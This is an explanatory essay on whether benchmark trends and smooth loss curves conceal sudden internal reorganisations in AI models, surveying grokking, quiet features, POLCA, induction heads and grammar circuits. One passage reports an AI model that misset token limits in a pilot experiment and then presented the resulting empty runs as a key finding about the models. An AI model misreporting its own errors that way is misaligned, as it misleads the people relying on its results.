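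Fitting S-curves removes more detail. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A later model that solved the tasks GPT-5 always failed, but failed the ones GPT-5 always solved, could have the same horizon despite working very differently. A general rise or fall in success would still move the curve. The ECI's fitting procedure also absorbs jumps on individual benchmarks, whether they come from the scoring rule or from the models. At 14 ECI points a year, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months. The index would show this as ordinary progress because the benchmark's steep slope accounts for it.

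Frontier trends also count only the best model to date:

best score at time t = max C_m over all models released by t

This quantity can never fall. If a reorganization made a new model worse than its predecessor, the trend would leave that model out. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on the ECI in March 2025, and the May version scored 143.0. The difference is within the margin of error, but a real setback would be left out of the trend in the same way. A model far above the previous record would show up clearly. Epoch's finding of an acceleration doesn't depend on this selection, since it held when Epoch used the main numbered releases instead.

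Staggered releases by several developers make the steps in the trend smaller. If a single developer released one model a year, each scoring 14 points higher than the last, the best score would rise 14 points at a time. With seven such developers releasing at evenly spaced times, it would rise two points about every seven weeks, even though each developer's own models still improved by 14 points at a time. Anthropic's Opus line gained five points between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nearly twice the rate of the trend. The frontier trend includes neither model because neither set a record. Plotting each developer's models separately would show such jumps, but each score would still be an average over tasks.

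### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

The ECI gives each model one number. Two models with the same number have the same expected score on every benchmark, but their actual scores can differ a great deal. If two benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and amount of noise, a model that scores 80% on the first and 40% on the second gets the same index as a model with those scores reversed. Lee found a milder version of this in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind it on software engineering.

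Epoch has also tested models on its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' output by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that the model could take over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

The next versions of these models shared the top of the ECI but no longer performed equally on Epoch's work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and that neither met the employee standard on any task. A buyer comparing them only on the ECI would have missed this practical difference.

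This is evidence that one score loses information about behaviour, but not that the two models have different ontologies, because many other differences could produce the gap. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra could have understood token limits and still made this error by failing to check its setup. Fable 5.2 might check its work more carefully or have had more training on office tasks. The October round also had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few of them could account for most of a 17-point gap.

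### What steady trends have forecast

Gradualists can point out that these trends, despite their smoothing, have predicted a good deal. Epoch's line was within about a point of GPT-6 Astra's initial score of 166. Astra's revised score of 169 was roughly two to four points above the line but still inside the prediction interval, and Fable 5.2 landed at the interval's upper edge. METR's trend was also useful, although its forecast was too low. It was much more accurate than ignoring the trend and expecting progress to stall. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster predicted 24 hours, but even this looked low once Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

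A restructuring with large practical effects should move some benchmark. The ECI's components cover programming, mathematics, science questions, writing and computer use, so a model's scores would change if new concepts made it far better or far worse at many of these. The index did register the arrival of reasoning models, so it can detect a broad change. Between then and June 2026, no record-setting model beat the previous record by more than about six points, or five months of progress. It is therefore unlikely that reorganized concepts gave any model released in that period a sudden, general leap in ability.

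The argument is much weaker for the change that de Blanc described, in which an agent's goals lose their meaning but it keeps its skills. A model could answer questions about medicine, law and programming as well as before, but apply a learned rule about harm to a different set of cases. Its scores on capability benchmarks would probably change little.

### What release data leave out

Like models of different sizes, successive releases are different models with different training, so a difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 may not be a change that either model went through. Each model also adds only one point to the trend, measured after its training ended, and its date depends partly on when the developer chose to release the model.

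Benchmarks also contain only questions that people already know how to write and grade. If a model began to describe cells in terms that no biologist uses, its answers to existing biology questions might become slightly more accurate, but none of those questions would cover the new terms. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* also points out that a model's average accuracy is little guide to why it succeeds or how its abilities will generalize. Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so the index needs new, harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. People write those benchmarks to test tasks that current models still do poorly, and even a large number of them can miss a change that nobody has thought to look for.

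## Small networks trained to reveal hidden changes

When researchers train a small network on arithmetic or a textbook algorithm, they know in advance what it has to learn. They can sometimes work out exactly how the network computes its answers. They can also save checkpoints often enough to tell when an internal change happened and compare that timing with the loss curve.

### Accuracy that arrives late

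In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 follows 4. In the best-known run, they trained it on half of the table and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The researchers called this delayed generalization grokking.

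The training curves did not show that a change was coming. The loss on the held-out half was misleading in a different way. It rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, as if the network were steadily getting worse, and then fell.

The delay depends on training data being scarce. In a related task that involved combining permutations of five objects, the network had to train on about a quarter of the table of combinations to generalize in the available time. Near that limit, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose roughly together.

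### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and began to generalize after about 10,000.

The network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, so that counting up to 113 goes around the circle k times and ends where it began. To add a and b, the network does the following:

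1. Its input weights turn the two numbers into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

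The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. This network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4.

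Nanda and colleagues checked this account in detail. The five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's raw output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

### Three stages

Once the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they searched earlier checkpoints for it. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track how far a mechanism has developed before the behaviour changes. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the five frequencies from the output, so it falls as the trigonometric algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the five frequencies, and it rises as the network stops answering those examples from memory.

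| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The shift appears to come from weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. The network can fit the training data by memorization or by trigonometry, but trigonometry requires smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

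Both sides of the debate can use this result. Test accuracy jumped, but the circuit behind it had been growing for about 8,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking, "rather than being a sudden shift", comes from the gradual strengthening of a mechanism and the later removal of the memorized answers, which supports the gradualists. But during those 8,000 epochs, training and test loss were both flat while the network went from looking up answers to computing them geometrically. Its way of representing numbers changed completely even though its answers to the training questions stayed the same, so the flat curves were no evidence that the representation was stable.

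Some internal changes were also fairly quick. During cleanup, the total size of the weights fell sharply, and the weights concentrated on a few frequencies much faster than before.

Researchers can define the progress measures only after they understand the finished network, so Nanda and colleagues could not have used them to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all evidence of internal early warnings is retrospective in this way.

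It is also unclear how much of grokking is specific to the setup. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization, yet Power's million-step run used no weight decay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. The researchers induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it is best known.

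A more recent result favours the view that the change is gradual. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a model to combine two memorized facts. On combinations like those in training, models used identical internal paths whether or not they had grokked. The researchers concluded that the model gradually connects more of its memorized facts to an existing path, rather than suddenly acquiring a new way of reasoning.

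### Features that earn nothing at first

Grokking happens when a network sees the same few thousand examples again and again. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found hidden progress in transformers that saw their training data only once. They trained 18,544 models across ten problems with well-known solutions, including binary addition and multiplication, several graph searches, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Training budgets mostly ranged from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

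On six of the ten tasks, the best loss achievable on a given budget stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of budgets, then dropped quickly. Loss followed the same pattern within single training runs. On the largest-sum task, the pattern appeared only with lists of more than 16 numbers.

The team then looked for intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition. For each one, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer and sequence position to read it from the model's activations. They fitted each probe on 10,000 examples that the model had not trained on and tested it on 1,000 more. They also fitted probes to networks with random weights, because even a random network passes along some information about its input.

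The probes could recover several intermediate results before the task loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues called these results "quiet features". "Loud features" appeared only during or after the drop. One loud feature was the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers ending at the current number.

Binary addition shows how a model can learn something useful and gain nothing from it. Take an output bit z somewhere in the middle of the answer. It depends on the two input bits x and y at that position and on the carry c from the previous one:

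z = x ⊕ y ⊕ c

The result of ⊕ is 1 if an odd number of the terms are 1. A model that can determine c but has not learned to combine it with x and y still has a 50% chance of being right, and its loss on that bit is 0.69 nats. A model that can determine x ⊕ y but not c does hardly any better. Once a model can combine c with x ⊕ y, its loss falls to zero. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the other tasks are similarly all-or-nothing.

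A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test this, the researchers removed each quiet feature from the activations x by moving them the shortest distance to a point where the probe gives both possible values a probability of one half:

x* = x − [(w·x + b)/‖w‖²] · w

Here w and b are the probe's weights and offset. They compared the damage with that from removing a random direction:

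| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy, compared with a random direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
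| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Breadth-first search | Points waiting for a visit | −43.6 |
| Largest sum | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

Most of these features clearly matter, and the carry matters in every case. The results for the next bit of the first number are erratic. It is essential at 32 bits but irrelevant at 16, and the team doesn't explain why. The model may store that bit in more than one place, in which case removing one copy would do no harm.

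In an extended version of the paper, removing the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss from less than a billionth of a nat to 0.03 nats per token. For an 18-token answer, the exact-match formula predicts an accuracy of about 57% at that loss, close to what the researchers measured. A loss of 0.03 would look excellent on most loss curves, even though the model gets about two in five answers wrong.

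The models in these tests had already mastered the tasks, so the tests show that the finished model needs the carry, but not that the carry's early appearance caused the later drop in loss. Showing that would require interfering with the carry feature while it was forming.

Naidu and colleagues also found that many quiet features were once again harder to read in models with the largest budgets. In the 2025 version, they described these features as disappearing. In the published version, they say more cautiously that the probes got worse but still did better than on random networks. The models may have switched to other representations after solving the task, but nobody has checked. The comparison is also between models with different budgets, so it may not reflect a change within any one model.

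### Splitting the loss by example and direction

In both of these cases, the researchers knew which mechanism to look for. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) tried to find hidden changes without knowing this in advance. Their method, Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), splits each change in the loss in two ways.

The first split is by example, as in the studies of individual tokens. Because one token can depend on several skills, POLCA also splits by direction in parameter space, the space in which each of the model's parameters is one coordinate. Between two checkpoints the parameters move from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. For an example x and a direction b, the share of the loss change that comes from movement along b is approximately

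[slope of the loss on x along b] × [distance moved along b] = ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩

The full method also corrects for curvature. Adding up these shares over training gives a curve, called the projected loss, for each example and direction. An algorithm then groups examples whose curves have a similar shape, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss around the current parameters. At regular intervals, the researchers take the direction of greatest curvature at right angles to all those already chosen. They discard directions along which the average loss rises over the whole of training, since these mostly reflect oscillation.

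The first test of POLCA used 50 directions and a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the thousands digit from the others but didn't isolate the skill of carrying, since the best group was only 51.4% carries. The best group was 97.3% carries with POLCA and 79.2% with an older method that splits the loss by individual parameters. The POLCA group contained about 74% of the relevant carries.

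This gap somewhat overstates POLCA's advantage because the comparison uses the best group from each method, and POLCA produced several groups for each direction while the ordinary loss curves produced two in total. But a purity of 97.3% is far too high for luck alone, and other groups reached 94.6% and 90.3%.

The team then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and examined its predictions on 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the test for oscillation, and 22 of those had at least one group of tokens that a simple grammatical label could describe. One group was commas after a parenthetical phrase, and another was words such as "from" and "the" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups had sudden changes in projected loss while their ordinary loss was smooth. Groups based on ordinary loss had sudden changes only very early in training.

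This result is harder to judge than the arithmetic one because there is no known correct answer to check it against. The researchers refined the labels by hand, and labels based on parts of speech can only reveal grammatical groups. Their finding about ordinary loss also seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who saw drops in the ordinary loss of individual tokens at every stage of training. But Wang and colleagues used much larger models and chose examples with an especially strong signal to display, so the two results may be compatible.

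### Whether the directions create the breaks

POLCA's claim that the hidden changes are sudden depends on the choice of directions. Suppose a model's parameters move at a steady speed and its loss falls at a steady rate, but the parameters' path bends halfway through. They move only along one direction before the bend and only along another after it. The projected loss for the second direction stays flat until the bend, then abruptly starts to fall. The bend is a real change in how the parameters move, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned a new concept.

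The June 2025 preprint compared the Hessian directions with random ones only by how pure the groups were. Random directions did nearly as well, with a best group that was 90.2% carries. The version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also counts hidden breakthroughs, and here the difference is large:

| Directions | Purest group of carries | Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough |
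|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| Hessian, with checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Random | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| None (ordinary loss) | 51.4% | 0% |

So the ability to pick out carries hardly depends on which directions are used, but the late breaks depend on them almost entirely. Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that random directions are not good enough to find late breakthroughs. This is plausible, because fifty random directions in a space of 9.5 million dimensions capture, on average, about five millionths of the squared distance that the parameters travel, so they would miss most real events too.

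The comparison rules out the possibility that splitting the loss and grouping the results produces late breaks automatically, because random directions would then produce them too. High-curvature directions could still produce breaks because of how the researchers select them. Each one comes from a particular moment in training and may matter mostly around that time. Shuffling the checkpoints doesn't settle this, since the directions still come from the same set of moments. The researchers do note that a direction's breakthroughs are not directly associated with the step at which they sampled it, which counts against the selection explanation. A stronger test would apply POLCA to a model known to learn gradually and count the breaks it finds.

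The definition of a breakthrough is also generous. For each projected loss curve f, the researchers find the time t at which

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

is largest, with Δ set to 100 steps. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times is later than step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. But every curve has a point where this quantity is largest, however gentle the curve is. On a falling curve, it is also largest where the drop levels off and not where it begins. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups whose sharpest bend comes late, and it doesn't measure how sharp the bend is.

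### Hidden changes and sudden ones

In all three designs, the ordinary loss is a poor guide to when a model learns something. The trigonometric circuit began to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss fell, and the carry was readable while the loss on addition was still flat. In POLCA's arithmetic model, carrying never stood out in the ordinary loss curves.

The smoothness argument, however, is about changes that are sudden as well as hidden, and the evidence for those is much weaker. In modular addition, the change hidden by the loss was mostly gradual, and the sudden change showed clearly in the test loss. The quiet features similarly build up during the plateau, and the loss drops once the model can combine them. Both experiments are consistent with the premise that a sudden restructuring would disturb the curve, but they contradict a stronger assumption often made alongside it, that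 a model whose loss is not changing is not changing inside. Of the three experiments, only POLCA reports changes that are both hidden and sudden, and its evidence for suddenness is the part of its results most sensitive to the choice of directions.

### From toy tasks to pretraining

Large-scale pretraining differs from these experiments in ways that should matter. A language model sees most of its text once or a few times, so it can't reach near-zero training loss by memorizing and then stay there for thousands of epochs. It also learns a huge number of things at once, while the modular-addition network learns one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, no study has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

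In the most direct comparison, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) looked for the same kind of structure that Nanda found, periodic features for numbers, in models learning from ordinary text. Features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 strengthened smoothly from the start of training, with no sudden transition. The paper attributes this to the constant supply of varied text, which gives the model no fixed set of examples to memorize. Transformers that learned nine-digit addition also improved smoothly, without grokking.

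Other studies have found something closer to grokking, using a different definition of it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares grammar questions whose key phrases had already appeared in the training text with questions whose key phrases had not. Models with 35 to 130 million parameters could do well on the familiar phrases first and improve on the unfamiliar ones only later. Their attention patterns and internal representations of the grammatical concepts changed over the same period. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a larger model that saw its data roughly once also generalized late, but at different times for different groups of data. If that is typical, these transitions would largely average out in the aggregate loss.

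A single pretraining run may also include both sudden and gradual changes. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), probes for sentiment rose from chance to their final accuracy within 1,000 steps, while probes for syntax improved gradually.

Classic grokking experiments train on a small dataset with many repetitions, often with a penalty on large weights. Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, can come closer to these conditions than pretraining does, and the model may already have values learned in earlier training. None of these experiments tested whether a fine-tuned model reorganizes its concepts while its loss stays flat.

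## Induction heads and grammar circuits as they form in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also go through internal changes that researchers can date. In the two best-studied cases, models form induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and attention heads that follow grammatical relations. Both changes happen within a short part of a long training run and affect the loss, though one effect is much easier to see than the other.

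### Two heads that continue a pattern

A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each token, and attention heads move information between these sets. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that position.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The last time B appeared, C came next, so C is a reasonable prediction. A model can arrive at it with two heads in different layers:

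1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The third position, which holds C, now also carries the information that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the fifth position, the second B. The query matches any position that comes right after a B, so the head attends to the third position.
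3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it finds there. This raises the probability that the model gives to C.

The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones, so it is a general rule rather than a memory of particular phrases. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues defined an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) as an attention head that follows this procedure on repeated random sequences. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some of these heads also made looser matches, including one that linked corresponding words across English, French and German versions of the same sentence.

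### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models of up to 40 layers through training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more preceding text, with a simple score:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

They averaged this over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. In models with more than one layer, the gain was less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at the 500th position that it gets at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period.

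The aggregate loss curve had only a small bump, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. The researchers found no other point in training where the flattening curve steepened again.

The bump is easy to overlook, but the improvement behind it is not tiny. The gain from context grew by about 0.25 nats. Most positions in these models' 8,192-token texts come after the 500th, so if later positions benefited at least as much, the change lowered the aggregate loss by roughly the same amount. A sudden drop of that size would be obvious, but this one was spread over billions of tokens while the loss was already falling quickly. It also looks small on a graph that starts at about 11 nats, the initial loss of a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

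*What Survives the Reset* (2026) finds a similar size by comparing two small models. One inherited weights from a "donor" model trained on 100 million words of English, and it formed induction heads early. While only that model had them, its perplexity was about 30% better, or roughly 0.3 nats. The gap mostly closed when the other model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words. But induction may not explain all of the lead, because a model with a donor trained on an artificial language was 15% ahead before any of the models had induction heads.

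The loss on individual tokens shows much more of what happened. Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. The models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The researchers also tracked the losses on 10,000 separate tokens, and the path these losses traced through training turned sharply during this period.

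### Testing whether induction heads cause the jump

Two things that happen at the same time need not be cause and effect. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In an ordinary transformer the second head depends on the first, so a one-layer model can't build the circuit. The "smeared key" design mixes each position's key with the one before it:

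k′_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the original key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ turns α into a weight between 0 and 1. Each key can carry information about the previous token, so a single layer is enough. One-layer models with this design developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely do, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

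The team also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. This is strong causal evidence, but only for small models. For the largest models, the team had about 15 snapshots per training run and did no such removals. It suggested that the jump might mark a more general event, in which a model first learns to combine heads across layers and induction is only one of the results. If so, the same modest bump in the loss would hide an even broader internal change.

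### Grammar in a masked language model

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" while another links "nests" to "builds". The researchers call this specialization syntactic attention structure. They measured it by choosing the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest link was correct.

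The changes came in a consistent order across training runs:

1. The attention structure appeared in a sharp spike, and the loss began to drop steeply.
2. The structure levelled off while the loss continued to drop.
3. The model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "These patients do respect themselves" from "These patients do respect himself".

The steep part of the loss curve lasted 20,000 to 30,000 of the 300,000 steps the team analysed. An observer watching only the loss would have known that something was happening. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced both accuracy scores with continuous measures, so the scoring rule did not create them.

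To find out whether the structure matters, the team added a term to the training objective that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

| Treatment of the attention structure | Prediction loss | Accuracy on grammar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
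| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the later jump in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the structure's formation causes the jump. But models can learn some grammar without it, since the suppressed models still scored well above the 50% expected by chance. Among 25 ordinary BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more of the structure did not have better grammar or lower loss.

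The suppressed models learned a different strategy from about step 6,000, apparently one that relies more on distant context. The two strategies compete. When the researchers lifted the penalty early, the grammatical structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, but when they waited until the models had learned the alternative, the spike never occurred. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the transition produced the worst models.

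The suppressed runs also directly show abrupt changes during a smooth decline in loss. Chen and colleagues tested how well these models filled in a missing word when they could see only a limited number of surrounding tokens. Performance improved abruptly at one context length after another, starting with the longest, while the overall loss declined gradually. In ordinary BERT, performance at all lengths seemed to improve at once, and the loss dropped sharply. We would expect this difference if abrupt changes average out in the overall loss only when they are staggered. It could also be partly an artefact, because the ordinary models changed later in training, when the saved checkpoints were further apart.

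A short suppression also changed the final model. The model suppressed for 3,000 steps reached almost the same loss as ordinary BERT, but its predictions still differed more from ordinary BERT's than the predictions of two ordinary models with different seeds typically differ from each other.

### Stages in the loss landscape

Both of these studies began with a structure that researchers already knew how to recognize. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes without specifying a structure in advance. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures how much freedom a model's parameters have to move without making the loss worse. Take the parameters near a minimum w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of those whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

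V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly because many changes to the parameters make little difference.

In a model with two parameters, if the loss rises like the square of the distance in both directions, V is the area of a disc and shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is 1. If one direction is flat, V shrinks like the square root of ε, and λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller reduces V by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. Two solutions with the same loss can have different values of λ. λ also measures complexity, in the sense that a model is simpler if it depends on the precise values of fewer parameters.

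The team estimated λ at each checkpoint by letting the parameters wander randomly nearby and recording how much the loss rose. It placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage. In a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, it found five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
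|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and becomes much better at in-context learning |
| 5 | After 17,000 | None |

The heads that would later form the induction circuit were already exchanging information in stage 2, before the researchers could measure any effect on the model's outputs or attention patterns. The first half of the circuit formed in stage 3 and the second half in stage 4.

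In stage 3, λ fell, so the model became simpler by this measure even as new structure was forming in it. The team could not fully explain this. Theories of saddle-to-saddle dynamics don't account for it either, because they describe networks that only become more complex as they learn.

A second model in the study comes closer to the worry about values that stop applying. It had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear rule from examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions on typical inputs kept improving, but it became worse at learning from unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many of the weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales activations, shrank to zero. A loss measured on typical inputs would not have revealed the decline on large inputs, although that decline was gradual rather than sudden.

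So far the method has detected changes only in retrospect, which limits its use as a warning system. The researchers smoothed the finished curve of λ before locating the points where it levelled off, and nobody can be sure that a curve has reached a plateau between two stages until it starts moving again. They expected the method to reveal only large-scale changes, and thought that changes in larger models might be more gradual.

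### Sharp changes from smooth parts

A model can improve suddenly without a sudden cause. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that showed two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to supply that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorize them. At first it picked one of the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. After a long plateau, the loss dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

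Several heads learned the same behaviour, and their contributions added up. The strongest could solve about 98% of the problems by itself, but the others together did about as well without it. This redundancy doesn't explain the sudden drop, because models trained with only one head in the second layer still went through a plateau and a sharp improvement, though somewhat later.

The explanation lies in how the parts of the circuit depend on one another. The researchers held selected activations at their ideal values throughout training, so that the model had to learn only what remained. They identified three parts:

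- copying the previous token's identity forward
- matching the query to the right position
- copying the label found there to the output

With the other parts already in place, the model learned label-copying along a smooth curve with no plateau, and matching along a nearly smooth one. When it had to learn several parts together, the plateau and sharp drop returned.

A simplified version with one number for each part shows why. If the circuit's strength is the product abc and its ideal value is s, gradient descent gives

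τ · da/dt = bc(s − abc)

and similar equations for b and c. This adds a third factor to the two-weight equations for deep linear networks, and it produces a plateau for the same reason. If b and c are already at their final values, the plateau disappears and a rises smoothly from the start.

Singh and colleagues also delayed the learning of each part separately. Adding more kinds of character made matching harder to learn, and adding more labels made copying slower to learn. Either change postponed the sharp drop in loss.

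This is good evidence that no sudden event has to trigger the formation of induction heads. But the model learns each part smoothly only when the others are already in place. In an ordinary run of the simplified equations, a, b and c all grow slowly and then accelerate together, so each part rises fairly suddenly. Gradualists can fairly say that the process is continuous and has detectable precursors, but they can't conclude from this experiment that the circuit grows at a steady rate.

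*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction scores rose sharply during training, even though the examples that contributed most to induction were spread evenly over the whole run. Influential examples from before or after the transition also promoted induction when the researchers moved them into it, and the induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that period. The sharp rise apparently did not depend on the model seeing particular text at a particular time.

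The training setup can also affect how sharp a transition is. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared three models with about a billion parameters. Their induction circuits reached full size after about 6 billion tokens on one collection of text, and after 20 to 23 billion on another. Far later, in a separate change, heads began to send much of their attention to the first token of a text. This change was sharp in one model but gradual in another that had a different architecture and was trained on the same data.

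### Sudden on which axis?

Some critics accept these measurements but think the word "stages" overstates them. They argue that an ability that needs several components will improve along an S-shaped curve, and that every known transition of this kind takes up more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic axis. They also expect the behaviours most relevant to safety to be spread over a large part of a model's parameters. Such behaviours might develop without any transition, or through a huge number of tiny ones that blur together.

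A change that runs from time t₁ to t₂, in a run that ends at T, takes up these shares of the two kinds of axis:

linear share = (t₂ − t₁) / T

logarithmic share = ln(t₂/t₁) / ln(T/t₀)

where t₀ is the first point on the logarithmic axis. Olsson and colleagues saw the change in their small models between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, in runs of 10 billion. That is 20% of a linear axis and 21% of a logarithmic axis that starts at the first snapshot, so it's hard to call it sudden on either. In their large models, the change from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens took up only 1–2% of training, but about 8% of a logarithmic axis. For long runs, then, replacing the logarithmic axis with a linear one makes the formation of induction heads look more sudden.

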